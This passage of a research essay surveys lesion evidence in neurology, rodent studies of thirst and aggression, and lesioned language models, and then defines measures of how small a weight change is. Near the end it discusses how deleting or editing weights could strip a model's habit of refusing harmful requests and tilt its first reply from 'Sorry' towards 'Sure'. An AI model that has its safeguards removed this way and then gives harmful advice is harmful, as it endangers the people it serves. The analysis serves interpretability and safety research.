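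A double dissociation is better evidence. Here an injury to area *a* impairs function *A* but not *B*, while an injury to area *b* impairs *B* but not *A*. *A* cannot simply be more fragile than *B*, because then the second injury would have impaired *A* as well. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. One patient could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that the brain has separate modules for applying spelling rules and for looking up whole words.

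A double dissociation between motives and intellect is probably not hard to find, since a stroke can leave someone unable to read without changing what he likes. But networks without separate modules can produce the same pattern. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a network that had learned to work out the meanings of 40 written words, some abstract and some concrete. Connections from the letters produced a rough meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units then pulled it towards the correct one. When Plaut cut connections from the letters, the network did worse on abstract words, and when he cut connections to the clean-up units, it did worse on concrete words. All the words used both sets of connections, but the concrete words, whose meanings had more features, relied more on the clean-up units.

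McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced an even sharper contrast in a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. The undamaged network got every verb right. They then trained it again in two impaired conditions:

| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
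| Regular ending inaudible 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

A psychologist who saw two groups of children with these scores might wrongly infer that regular verbs and exceptions have separate systems. The example casts less doubt on inferences about adults, because both impairments were present from the start of training. The second impairment came from faulty training examples, not from damage to the network.

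Bullinaria thinks that such results have misled people. In a small network, a single unit can matter so much that it is in effect a module, and damage can then produce dissociations in any direction by chance. With Nick Chater, he found that the double dissociations faded as the networks grew and spread the processing over more units. Only a single dissociation remained, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria does not dispute Plaut's result, but he points out that the two places Plaut damaged had different roles, and he suspects that much of the disagreement is about the word "module".

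Chance can also produce double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-route network came from the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage such a network at random hundreds of times, a few copies will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other. Publishing only these copies would make double dissociations seem common, and case reports are selected for the medical literature in an uncomfortably similar way.

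The same damage can have different effects in networks that differ only in what they have learned. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) cut connections in a model that names animals and artefacts. The damage impaired naming in general when the model had learned from one set of examples, but impaired the naming of artefacts more than animals when it had learned from another. They traced the difference to statistical properties of the examples, such as how many features each kind of item had.

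A double dissociation between motives and intellect would therefore support the conclusion that the two do not rely on all the same parts of the brain to the same degree. It would not show that any part serves motives alone or intellect alone.

### Comparing hundreds of patients

Studying more patients may not reveal which damaged area causes a deficit. In the standard method, researchers divide a brain scan into small cubes called voxels and test, for each voxel, whether damage there is more common among patients with the deficit. This treats the voxels as independent. But most of the patients have had strokes, which destroy the tissue supplied by a blocked artery, so voxels that share an artery tend to be damaged together regardless of their function.

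Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how much error this causes in the method's results. Because nobody knows for certain where a function is located, they took real scans from 581 stroke patients and invented the deficits. They chose a voxel, pretended that some function depended on it alone, and labelled a patient "affected" if the stroke had destroyed that voxel. Then they ran the standard analysis and measured the distance between the chosen voxel and the centre of the area the analysis identified. They did this for 90,469 voxels.

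The average error was 15.7 millimetres, which is enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the branching of the arteries, and many of them pointed towards the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the side of the brain. Repeating a study does not correct these errors, and using a larger group only makes researchers more confident in the wrong location, because the new patients' arteries branch in the same way.

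A single voxel is unrealistically small for the site of a function, so Mah and colleagues also simulated functions that occupied whole areas of cortex. A stroke that destroyed at least a fifth of an area had a 90% chance of causing a deficit. The average error in locating the function was 15.9 millimetres. In another simulation, damage to either of two areas, one frontal and one parietal, caused the deficit. The analysis placed the function mostly outside both areas, with its centre in the temporal lobe. Some studies of real patients had placed visuospatial neglect, a failure to notice things on one side, in the same part of the temporal lobe, while others had placed it in the frontal and parietal areas.

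A method that considered all the voxels together found both true areas and identified 80% of affected patients and 97% of unaffected ones. But Mah and colleagues warn that it needs hundreds or thousands of cases and might fail for functions that depend on more areas. Only a few dozen cases of acquired paedophilia have been published. Tumours also grow more often in some places than in others, though they do not follow arteries. Meningiomas, for example, grow from the membranes around the brain and press on its surface, so they will tend to implicate the same areas.

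### Lesion network mapping

Joyal's cases, and those of Scarpazza and colleagues, include damage in so many places that no single area could explain them all. Lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others introduced in 2015, is an attempt to find what such injuries have in common. Researchers trace each patient's lesion onto a standard brain. Then they use resting brain scans of healthy people, not of the patients, to map the areas whose activity rises and falls with activity at the site of the lesion. Finally, they overlay these maps and look for areas that appear in most of them.

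Scarpazza and colleagues used this method, with scans of 100 healthy people, to link their 19 cases of acquired paedophilia to a single network. The network covered 18 of the 19 lesions and included the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and an area at the back of the brain's midline. The lesion data were rather rough. The researchers had the original scans for only two patients, and in seven cases they drew the lesion from a written description. Four patients had a form of dementia with no distinct lesion, so the researchers used an average map of the damage it causes.

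In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 61 published cases of new aggression, 29 of which had appeared in an earlier network study of criminal behaviour. The lesions fell into two groups. The 14 lesions in the smaller group had connections like those of lesions that cause akinetic mutism, in which a patient is awake but hardly moves or speaks. Miller, Lu and colleagues associate this group with altered motivation, and the other 47 lesions, 25 of them from patients with reported criminal behaviour, with disinhibition.

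If this is right, researchers could use a scan to separate drive from restraint. But the labels are based on the maps, not on the patients' behaviour. Raters who did not know which group each patient was in searched the case descriptions for keywords, but this revealed no specific pattern of behaviour. The original reports did not describe the behaviour of 11 patients, whom Miller and colleagues included because their crimes were violent.

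In January 2026 researchers challenged the whole method. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Martijn van den Heuvel of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had noticed that a published network for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression. He and his colleagues then found nearly identical maps for conditions as different as migraine, insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. When they placed imaginary lesions at random in the brain, they got essentially the same map again. More than 200 published studies and at least seven clinical trials rely on the method.

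A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let *C* be a table of the connections between all pairs of voxels in the average healthy brain, and let *l* be a list of the share of patients with damage at each voxel. Ignoring the cut-offs that researchers apply, the combined map is *Cl*. If the lesions are widely scattered, the numbers in *l* are all similar, and *Cl* is roughly a map of how well connected each voxel is to the whole brain, which is the same for every condition.

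The maps for two conditions, A and B, will still differ by *C*(*l*_A − *l*_B), which is not zero if their lesions tend to be in different places. Defenders of the method rely on this difference. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Fox and his Harvard colleague Shan Siddiqi reanalysed their data and found that the maps did contain information specific to each condition. They argue that van den Heuvel's team left out the specificity tests, which compare the lesions behind one symptom with those behind others. Boes says that his laboratory uses matched comparison groups and checks whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients. Van den Heuvel replies that no extra test can fix a method that draws every network from a single table of connections, and his co-author Luca Cocchi thinks the method probably cannot be saved.

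Both sides accept that uncorrected maps for different conditions look alike, and that an overlap between lesions is not enough to identify a network for a particular symptom. Fox concedes that he and his colleagues never published a clear procedure for the tests that should follow. Cocchi does not deny that several conditions may involve the same network. They disagree about whether the remaining differences are informative enough to be useful.

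The best evidence so far suggests that whether lesion network mapping finds a symptom-specific network depends on the symptom. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, keeping their size and shape, and tested whether the real lesions overlapped more than the displaced ones. Lesions that cause visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed this test, and they pointed to plausible areas, such as the visual cortex for visual deficits. Lesions linked to migraine failed, as did a mixture of lesions from ten conditions. But there were only 11 migraine cases, so the test might have missed a real network.

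Scarpazza and colleagues did not compare their lesions with random ones or with lesions that cause other symptoms. They repeated the analysis with different groups of healthy people, but this tests whether the table of connections is stable, and random lesions would probably have passed too. Their result is therefore weak evidence for a network specific to acquired paedophilia, even though the network is not simply the one that van den Heuvel kept finding, which centred on the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal cortex. The aggression study provides stronger evidence because Miller and colleagues compared their lesions with 716 others that cause 22 different syndromes. Cui and colleagues object that such a varied pool is not much better than random lesions. A stricter test would compare aggressive patients with patients who became impulsive or apathetic without becoming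 aggressive.

### Lesions in language models

Researchers who study artificial networks can choose exactly which weights to damage and restore them afterwards. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about one billion weights each. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Together, these parts contain seven tables of weights. For each lesion, the researchers set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one table of one layer to zero, then gave the model 20 prompts from a test for aphasia. Another language model checked the answers for 21 symptoms. The researchers scored 112,426 answers from 2,528 lesions and compared them with 6,000 samples of human speech, mostly from people with aphasia.

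Feed-forward damage and attention damage had slightly different effects. About 59% of answers showed at least one symptom after feed-forward damage, and 57% did after attention damage. Feed-forward damage more often led to vague or formulaic answers that drifted off topic, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and word forms.

The differences between models and people were much larger. Human speakers had trouble finding words in 22% of samples, compared with 0.3% for the models. The models got stuck in repetition in 43% of answers, compared with 11% for people. In a smaller set of texts that speech therapists scored, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 from models did. These differences temper the agreement on six of eight counts in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't*. A damaged model may broadly resemble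 patients but still fail in different ways, which is a problem for step 3 even in language, where the case for a likeness is strongest.

Such experiments avoid several problems in neurology. The experimenter can test the model before damaging it, which is almost never possible with patients. The experimenter also chooses the lesions, so the layout of arteries and the places where tumours tend to grow do not bias the sample, and the results include lesions with no effect as well as those with dramatic effects. The model does not recover unless someone trains it again. An experimenter can also damage two parts separately and then together, as the example with two interchangeable units requires.

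But redundancy is still a problem, and it seems to get worse with size. In a model with seven billion weights, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and Roll and colleagues saw an effect only when they damaged several layers at once. Researchers can't test every combination, because even a small model with 16 layers has 112 tables of weights, and so about 5 × 10³³ combinations of intact and missing tables. They can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, but a sample may miss a rare combination that matters.

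Something like diaschisis also remains, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. Roll and colleagues found that damage to early layers did the most harm and damage in roughly the last 30% of layers did almost none. They suggest that models do their most essential work early, but early errors may do more harm simply because more layers process them.

Setting weights to zero may also produce activations that never occurred in training, so the model's behaviour may reflect that unusual state more than what the missing part normally does. Replacing the weights with their average gave similar results, which eases this concern. Roll and colleagues still describe their lesions as a stress test and do not claim to have found what each part normally does.

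The effects of damage depend on training as well as layout. Models fine-tuned to follow requests (instruction tuning) showed 81% fewer symptoms than versions with the same architecture that had not been. A lesion map made before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to the model afterwards.

These symptoms are all failures of language. In a similar experiment on motives, it would again be hard to tell a new drive from a lost restraint. If a model starts giving harmful advice after an experimenter deletes some weights, the deletion may have created a tendency to do harm or removed a habit of refusing. The experimenter can at least restore the weights and test how the model behaves when it has nothing to refuse.

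## How the brain represents motives

The effect of an injury on a motive depends on how the brain represents that motive. On the modular view, hunger, thirst and aggression each have a dedicated circuit. On the distributed view, each is a pattern of activity across neurons in much of the brain.

The modular and distributed views predict different effects from a focal perturbation. If thirst is modular, destroying its circuit should stop an animal drinking without affecting its eating, and stimulating the circuit should make it drink. Step 2 of the inference more or less assumes the modular view. If thirst is distributed, a small injury should weaken it only slightly, along with the damaged neurons' other functions, and stimulating a few cells should have little effect.

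Early experiments on the hypothalamus seemed to favour the modular view. Damage to its outer part, the lateral hypothalamus, stopped rats eating, and an electric current there made well-fed rats eat. The current did more than trigger chewing, since it could also make an animal press a lever that had brought it food in the past (Wise, 1968, *Organization of Eating and Drinking Sites in the Lateral Hypothalamus*). But the same damage almost always stopped rats drinking as well, so if eating and drinking had separate circuits, they lay very close together.

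### One electrode, several behaviours

Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1968), in *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus*, found that the same stimulation could produce different behaviours at different times. They put a rat with an electrode in its lateral hypothalamus into a cage with food, water and wooden wedges, and slowly raised the current until it reliably made the rat eat, drink or gnaw. Then they fixed the current and took away whatever the rat had chosen. A rat that had eaten, for example, now had only water and wood. After a few nights of stimulation, the same current made it drink or gnaw instead. When they put the food back, the rat showed the new behaviour about as often as the old one.

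Since the electrode and current had stayed the same, they concluded that learning helps determine which behaviour the stimulation produces. In *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* (1970), Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski argued that the hypothalamus is much less anatomically specific than most people assumed. If so, stimulating a known site could create an urge whose object depends on what the animal happens to find nearby.

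Wise offered a simpler explanation. Separate circuits for eating and drinking might lie under the same electrode and respond at different currents. For example, if a rat eats at 20 microamperes or more and drinks at 30 or more, a current of 25 will make it eat but not drink. If practice lowers both thresholds by 10, the same current will produce both behaviours, although neither circuit has changed its function.

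Wise tested eight rats daily for ten days and found that the threshold currents for eating and drinking fell in every rat, by between 2 and 47 microamperes. By the end, both thresholds were lower than either had been at the start.

He then tested 36 electrodes in 18 rats, this time offering food, water and wood separately and raising the current to as much as 100 microamperes. Of the 24 electrodes that produced any of the three behaviours, 23 produced more than one when first tested, and 15 produced all three. The rats with the other nine electrodes then spent five nights with an item they had ignored, receiving 30 seconds of current every five minutes. Only two of these electrodes came to produce all three behaviours. Most sites therefore produced several behaviours without repeated stimulation, which usually failed to add a missing one.

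This is a good reply to the claim that experience had changed what the circuits do, but, as Wise admitted, it does not show that there were separate circuits. The thresholds for eating and drinking at a given site were nearly equal, and they rose and fell together as he moved the electrode, so many of the same cells might have served both behaviours. An electrode excites almost everything near its tip, including fibres that are only passing through, so stimulation could not show whether the circuits were separate.

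### What finer methods found

A drug can be more selective than an electric current because it acts only on cells with the right receptors. Beideman and Goldstein (1970), in *Specificity of carbachol in the elicitation of drinking*, repeated Valenstein's procedure with carbachol, a drug that makes rats drink when injected into the hypothalamus. In nine rats, the first injection raised average water intake over the next hour from 3.9 to 13.6 millilitres. The researchers then took the water away and gave 15 more injections with only food and wood available. None of the rats began to eat more or to gnaw, and once they had water again, they drank as before.

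Natural hunger and thirst also affect evoked eating and drinking separately. Devor, Wise and colleagues (1970), in *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, studied 17 rats that both ate and drank when a current stimulated the hypothalamus. A meal reduced the evoked eating but not the drinking, while water reduced the drinking but not the eating. This would be surprising if the current produced a single, general urge to consume something.

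Optogenetics lets neuroscientists choose which type of cell to stimulate. They give selected neurons a gene that makes them sensitive to light, then switch those neurons on through an optical fibre. In a tiny part of the mouse hypothalamus, the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial nucleus (VMHvl), electric current made mice defensive, whereas light made them attack (Falkner and Lin, 2014, *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*). The current had probably also excited fibres from a separate, neighbouring defence circuit, so in this case the modular view was right.

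But a single type of cell can produce more than one behaviour. When researchers used light to stimulate VMHvl neurons that carry an oestrogen receptor, weak light made male mice mount other mice and strong light made them attack. Falkner and Lin could not say whether the same individual neurons caused both.

The results for eating are similarly mixed. *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability* reports that using light to stimulate only the lateral hypothalamus neurons that release GABA, an inhibitory chemical messenger, made all 31 mice eat. In an earlier experiment, electric current had made only 12 of 34 rats eat. Yet these neurons do not seem to produce specifically hunger. According to the review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, activating them makes animals consume water, alcohol, sugar or even wood. Stimulating only those that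 project to one area of the midbrain makes a mouse gnaw and lick whatever is closest, even if there is sugar further away.

Smaller groups of these neurons may be more specialised. Researchers have distinguished at least 15 types, and *Lateral Hypothalamus as a Motivation-Cognition Interface in the Control of Feeding Behavior* describes one that makes animals work for sugar without making them eat more of their ordinary food.

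Wise was right that separate circuits can lie under one electrode, and that a second behaviour can appear without any rewiring. Valenstein and his colleagues were also right that the site of stimulation does not always determine what the animal will want. If someone develops a strange urge after a brain injury, the location of the injury may explain why the urge is strong, but what the person wants depends on what they have learned or have within reach.

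### Thirst across the brain

These experiments measured how switching cells on changed an animal's behavior, but could not show what happened in the rest of its brain. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice as the animals drank until they were no longer thirsty. They used thin probes that record hundreds of neurons at once, and repositioned the probes over 87 sessions.

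The researchers held each mouse's head still and presented one of two smells. After one smell, the mouse could lick a spout for a drop of water, but after the other, licking brought nothing. A thirsty mouse responded to the water smell almost every time, for an average of 226 trials in all, and then stopped. The researchers presented the smells for several dozen more trials so they could compare the brain's response to the same smell when the mouse was thirsty and when it was sated.

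In a thirsty mouse, the water smell set off activity that began in the olfactory areas within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region within about 300. The mouse first licked at around 860 milliseconds. In a sated mouse, the same smell caused only a brief, weaker response, and the mouse did not lick.

Thirst also affected the brain before any smell arrived. The resting activity of about 35% of the neurons depended on whether the mouse was thirsty, and every region contained some of these neurons. As the mice became sated, 3,811 of them became more active and 4,584 became less active, so thirst did not produce a general increase in activity.

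Allen and colleagues summarised the pattern with a single number. Let *xᵢ* be the firing rate of neuron *i*, and give each neuron a fixed coefficient *cᵢ*, positive if it is more active in thirst and negative if it is less active. The score

*s* = *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *cₙxₙ*

is then high in a thirsty mouse and low in a sated one. Because it combines many neurons, the score can be reliable even if each neuron is noisy. It stayed high throughout a thirsty mouse's trials, whichever smell came. The list of coefficients was also almost at right angles to the corresponding lists for smell and for licking (82 and 84 degrees), so the score was not just a sign that the mouse was about to lick.

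So far this is evidence for the distributed view. But the researchers also let seven mice drink their fill and then used light to switch on a small group of neurons in the subfornical organ, a structure deep in the brain whose neurons respond to the concentration of the blood. The mice began to lick for water again and responded to 94% of the water smells, compared with 97% when they were naturally thirsty. They stopped when the light went off.

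The brain-wide pattern came back too. Of the neurons that had become less active as the mice drank, 67% became more active again, and 71% of those that had become more active became less active again. The thirst score returned to about its level shortly before the mice were full, but not to its level at the start of the session.

One reason for the shortfall is that activity in some regions did not return to its thirsty state. Allen and colleagues trained a program to tell from one region's activity whether a mouse was thirsty. During stimulation, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and two other frontal areas resembled that of a thirsty mouse, while activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex still resembled that of a sated one. Activity in the latter two areas may have reflected other information, such as a memory of recent drinking or signals from a full stomach. The team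 made only a few recordings from each area, so it is uncertain exactly which areas changed. The mice still drank, which suggests that a motive can guide behaviour even when some brain regions do not reflect it.

The experiment does not show which parts of the pattern matter. Allen and colleagues think only some of the regions are necessary for such a simple task. They also could not rule out that the pattern reflected general arousal, which might look the same in a hungry mouse.

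A later experiment makes it less likely that widespread neural activity related to hunger and thirst reflects only arousal. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water. About 20% of recorded neurons, spread over many regions, carried information about which the mouse would choose before an odor signaled that a choice was available. Because this activity distinguished food from water, arousal alone could not account for it.

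### Focal control of a distributed state

The two views of motives are therefore compatible. Activity in the subfornical organ, a small structure, can turn on thirst, but the resulting state involves neurons throughout the brain. To act on its thirst, the mouse also needs to know which smell means water and how to lick the spout. It had learned both before the stimulation began, and there is no reason to think that the stimulation supplied either.

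If damage to a control point abolishes a motive, everything else the motive requires may still be intact. Step 2 is right if it means that a small site can control a motive, but not if it means that the motive is stored there, separately from the rest of the mind. Richman and colleagues found that most neurons carrying information about the upcoming choice also carried information about other things, such as the smell, so some neurons contribute both to what the animal wants and to what it perceives.

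Having a control point does not make its effects predictable. When Richman and colleagues stimulated thirst cells in mice that were hungry but not thirsty, the mice sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes carried on eating. If they did switch, they often kept choosing water for ten seconds or more after the light went off. The researchers explain this with a model in which the state of the brain moves like a ball on uneven ground. If *x* is the ball's position and *U*(*x*) is the height of the ground, then in a short time *dt* the ball moves by

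*dx* = −*a*∇*U*(*x*) *dt* + *b* *dW*,

where ∇*U* is the slope, *dW* is a random jolt, and *a* and *b* set the strength of each. Hunger digs one hollow and thirst another. Stimulating the thirst cells deepens the thirst hollow, but the ball still needs a suitable jolt to leave the other one. Once it has moved, it tends to stay for a while even if the new hollow becomes shallow again.

If the model is right, the same perturbation can change behaviour in one animal but not another, or in the same animal on one occasion but not the next. This is another reason we cannot infer from a few striking clinical cases how often an injury has such effects.

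An artificial network might also have control points. One candidate is a persona subspace, a few activation directions that track what kind of character a language model is portraying. But we cannot learn from the mouse experiments whether a model has a persona subspace that acts as a control point.

### Aggression as a line attractor

An aggressive mood can outlast the provocation, even though no obvious bodily need sustains it the way a shortage of water sustains thirst. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for an explanation in the VMHvl, a region of the hypothalamus. Stimulating its oestrogen-receptor neurons makes mice attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks, yet very few of these neurons are active specifically during an attack.

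Researchers recorded neural activity in six male mice during encounters with other mice and fitted a model that reduced each animal's activity to seven or eight numbers. One of these numbers behaved very differently from the rest. It was low while the mouse sniffed an intruder, higher while it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and highest during an attack. It stayed high between bouts of fighting and faded over tens of seconds after the intruder left. About 20% of the neurons contributed to it. Mice in which it faded more slowly tended to be more aggressive.

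A line attractor is a set of stable states arranged along a line. It behaves like a ball in a long, level trough, which rolls back down if pushed up the side but stays where it stops if pushed along the trough. The position along the line can therefore store a quantity, such as how aggressive the mouse is. The brain's version is like a slightly tilted trough, where the ball creeps back towards its starting point, which is why Nair and colleagues call the attractor approximate.

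In the simplest version, activity *x* along the line obeys *dx*/*dt* = −*x*/*τ* + *input*. Without input, a fraction e^(−*t*/*τ*) of the activity remains after *t* seconds. After 20 seconds, 82% remains if *τ* is 100 seconds, but less than 2% if *τ* is 5 seconds. If a brief pulse adds 1 to *x* every 20 seconds, the pulses add up when *τ* is 100 seconds, and the first three peaks are 1, 1.82 and 2.49. When *τ* is 5 seconds, each peak is about 1 because almost nothing is left of the previous pulse.

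Recordings alone could not show that the VMHvl sustains this activity itself, since another region might have been driving it. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating individual neurons. This requires fixing the mouse's head, which prevents it from fighting. But watching other mice fight moves activity along the same line, and about 70% of the contributing neurons are the same. So they let each mouse watch a fight, identified the neurons that contributed most to the line attractor, and removed the other mice. Then they used a laser to activate five of these neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses.

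In eight mice, activity along the line rose with each pulse and faded slowly, without returning to its starting level before the next pulse. It stopped rising after the third pulse, so the trough has an end. The researchers also stimulated five neurons that contributed to a faster signal at right angles to the line. Activity in that direction jumped during each pulse and then fell back, like a ball pushed up the side of the trough. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons moved activity in neither direction.

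Activity also rose and persisted in neurons of the line attractor other than the five stimulated cells. This held even when the researchers excluded neurons within 50 micrometres of a target, which the laser might have hit by accident. Vinograd and colleagues then stimulated neurons one at a time and estimated that one neuron clearly influenced the other in about 36% of the pairs they tested within the attractor. In mice with stronger influences between these neurons, activity along the line faded more slowly. The persistence therefore seems to depend on connections among many neurons, although a handful of cells can start it.

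It is less clear whether the stimulation made the mice feel aggressive. Their behaviour did not visibly change, but they had no opponent and could not have attacked one. The experiment shows that a focal perturbation can shift a persistent state of the network. Evidence that this state promotes aggression comes from other experiments, in which researchers stimulated many more cells in freely moving mice.

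Even a persistent state of this kind fades within a minute or two, too soon to count as a motive. A mouse's tendencies to become aggressive and to stay aggressive are more lasting, and they probably depend on the strength of its neural connections. In an artificial network, the passing state would correspond to activations and the connection strengths to weights. The laser changed only the passing state. To learn what a small weight change might do, we would want to alter a few connections and test the animal's temperament weeks later.

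### From mouse drives to human values

All this evidence concerns innate drives in rodents, and even these are not all represented in the same way. Nair and colleagues found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area, a nearby part of the hypothalamus that controls mating. Many of its neurons responded to particular actions, such as mounting, much as the modular view would predict.

Thirst may be especially likely to have a control point. Mammals have cells that respond to the concentration of the blood, and evolution has had a very long time to connect them to whatever a thirsty animal needs to do. The body has no comparable sensor for honesty, which people learn to value over many years from their parents, from stories and from the embarrassment of being caught in a lie. That value may depend on so many memories and habits that no small site can switch it off.

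However, learned values may make use of older systems. The mice had to learn which smell meant water, but a few innate thirst cells determined whether they acted on it. Mr B.'s love of Johnny Cash was also learned, and it came and went as a current in a small part of his brain was turned on and off. But a taste in music is very different from a moral conviction, and nobody has recorded thousands of neurons across a human brain while a conviction changed.

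## What makes a weight change small

Surgeons can measure a tumour in cubic centimetres, but a network's weights have no volume, so "small" in step 4 of the inference needs another definition. Researchers measure the size of a weight change in at least four ways: the number of weights that changed, the length (norm) of the change, its rank, and how far the model's outputs moved. A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

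### Four measures that disagree

The count is simply the number of weights that differ before and after. To get the length, or norm, treat the change as an arrow with one coordinate per weight and apply Pythagoras's theorem:

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²),

where δ₁ is the change in the first weight and *N* is the number of weights. Researchers often divide this by the length of the original weights, because a length of 5 means little on its own.

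The rank of a table of numbers is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it, where in a simple pattern every row is a multiple of the same row. A rank-one update uses a single pattern. It takes two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and changes the weights *W* to

*W*′ = *W* + *ba*ᵀ,

where the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *ba*ᵀ is *bᵢaⱼ*. For incoming activations *z*, the layer's output becomes

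*W*′*z* = *Wz* + (*a*·*z*)*b*.

The update adds *b* to the output, scaled by the dot product *a*·*z* (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). This dot product is large when *z* points along *a*, so the update acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

If a layer takes in 5,120 numbers and puts out 5,120, its table has 26.2 million weights. A rank-one update can change all of them, but only 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 numbers specify it, or 0.04% as many. An update of rank *r* needs *r* times as many numbers as a rank-one update. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular fine-tuning method, freezes *W* and trains only the numbers that specify the update. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), LoRA trains about 2.5 million numbers at rank one in Qwen2.5-7B, counting all the tables it adapts, and 81 million at rank 32.

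Three made-up changes to the same table show how far count, length and rank can come apart:

| Change | Weights changed | Length | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to one weight | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Add 0.001 to every weight | 26,214,400 | 5.12 | 1 |
| Add 0.001 to each weight on the diagonal | 5,120 | 0.07 | 5,120 |

None of these columns gives the effect on the outputs. Adding 10 to a weight does nothing if the activation it multiplies is always zero. To measure the effect, researchers usually calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model's probabilities *p* and the new model's probabilities *q*,

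KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens, and average it over many inputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the old model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and the new one gives each 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.37.

Real training can also produce changes that are small by one measure and large by another. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this training and found that only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. Yet in the four models for which they report rank, the change had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A LoRA update, by contrast, has a low rank but changes nearly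 every weight in the table.

The number of weights that appear to change depends on how the computer stores them. Many models use a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that rounding erases any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. If a weight is 1 and training adds 0.003, the stored weight is still 1. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, which makes each adjustment larger, most of the weights that had appeared untouched began to change. They think rounding is only part of the explanation, because five separate training runs from the same model had changed many of the same weights.

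Even fewer numbers can specify a change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems by adjusting just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The method extracts the strongest read and write directions from each existing table of weights and remixes them according to fixed random patterns. The 13 numbers set the strength of each pattern, and together they change weights in every layer.

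The size of the gain is less certain. A table elsewhere in the same paper, which uses a baseline from other researchers, lists the model's score before this training as 88% on these problems, which would leave a gain of under four points. The results on harder mathematics are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six tests from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. Supervised training, in which the model copies worked examples, produced much smaller gains with so few numbers. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before, in which case the 13 numbers may mostly have brought out a skill the model already had.

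Step 4 also requires that the change spare the network's abilities, and some measures of size predict this better than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and recorded how much it forgot about clothing. Across many training settings, some large changes caused no forgetting even though some small ones did. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, a length weighted towards sensitive directions for 58%, and the plain sum of the changes for 34%. The count and the rank did not usefully predict forgetting.

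In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker connection, with a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. Output distance is probably still the best of the four measures for predicting lost abilities, but it can miss a changed motive. Suppose a fine-tuned model behaves exactly as before on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 and very differently on the last, where the KL divergence is 5. The average across all the prompts is 0.0005, which is easy to mistake for no change.

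### Why direction matters

Two weight changes with the same count, length and rank can have quite different effects. *HypoLoop* (2026), a paper on automated weight editing, gives an example. An edit to the output layer can make a model favour certain answers regardless of the input, whereas an edit of the same size to an inner layer can change which inputs the model treats as alike.

A little calculus explains why. Let *B* be a number that measures some behaviour, such as the lead of "Sure" over "Sorry" in the model's scores for the first word of its reply to a harmful request. The gradient of *B*, written *g*, lists how fast *B* rises as each weight increases. For a short enough change δ,

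*B*(*w* + δ) ≈ *B*(*w*) + *g*·δ = *B*(*w*) + ‖*g*‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

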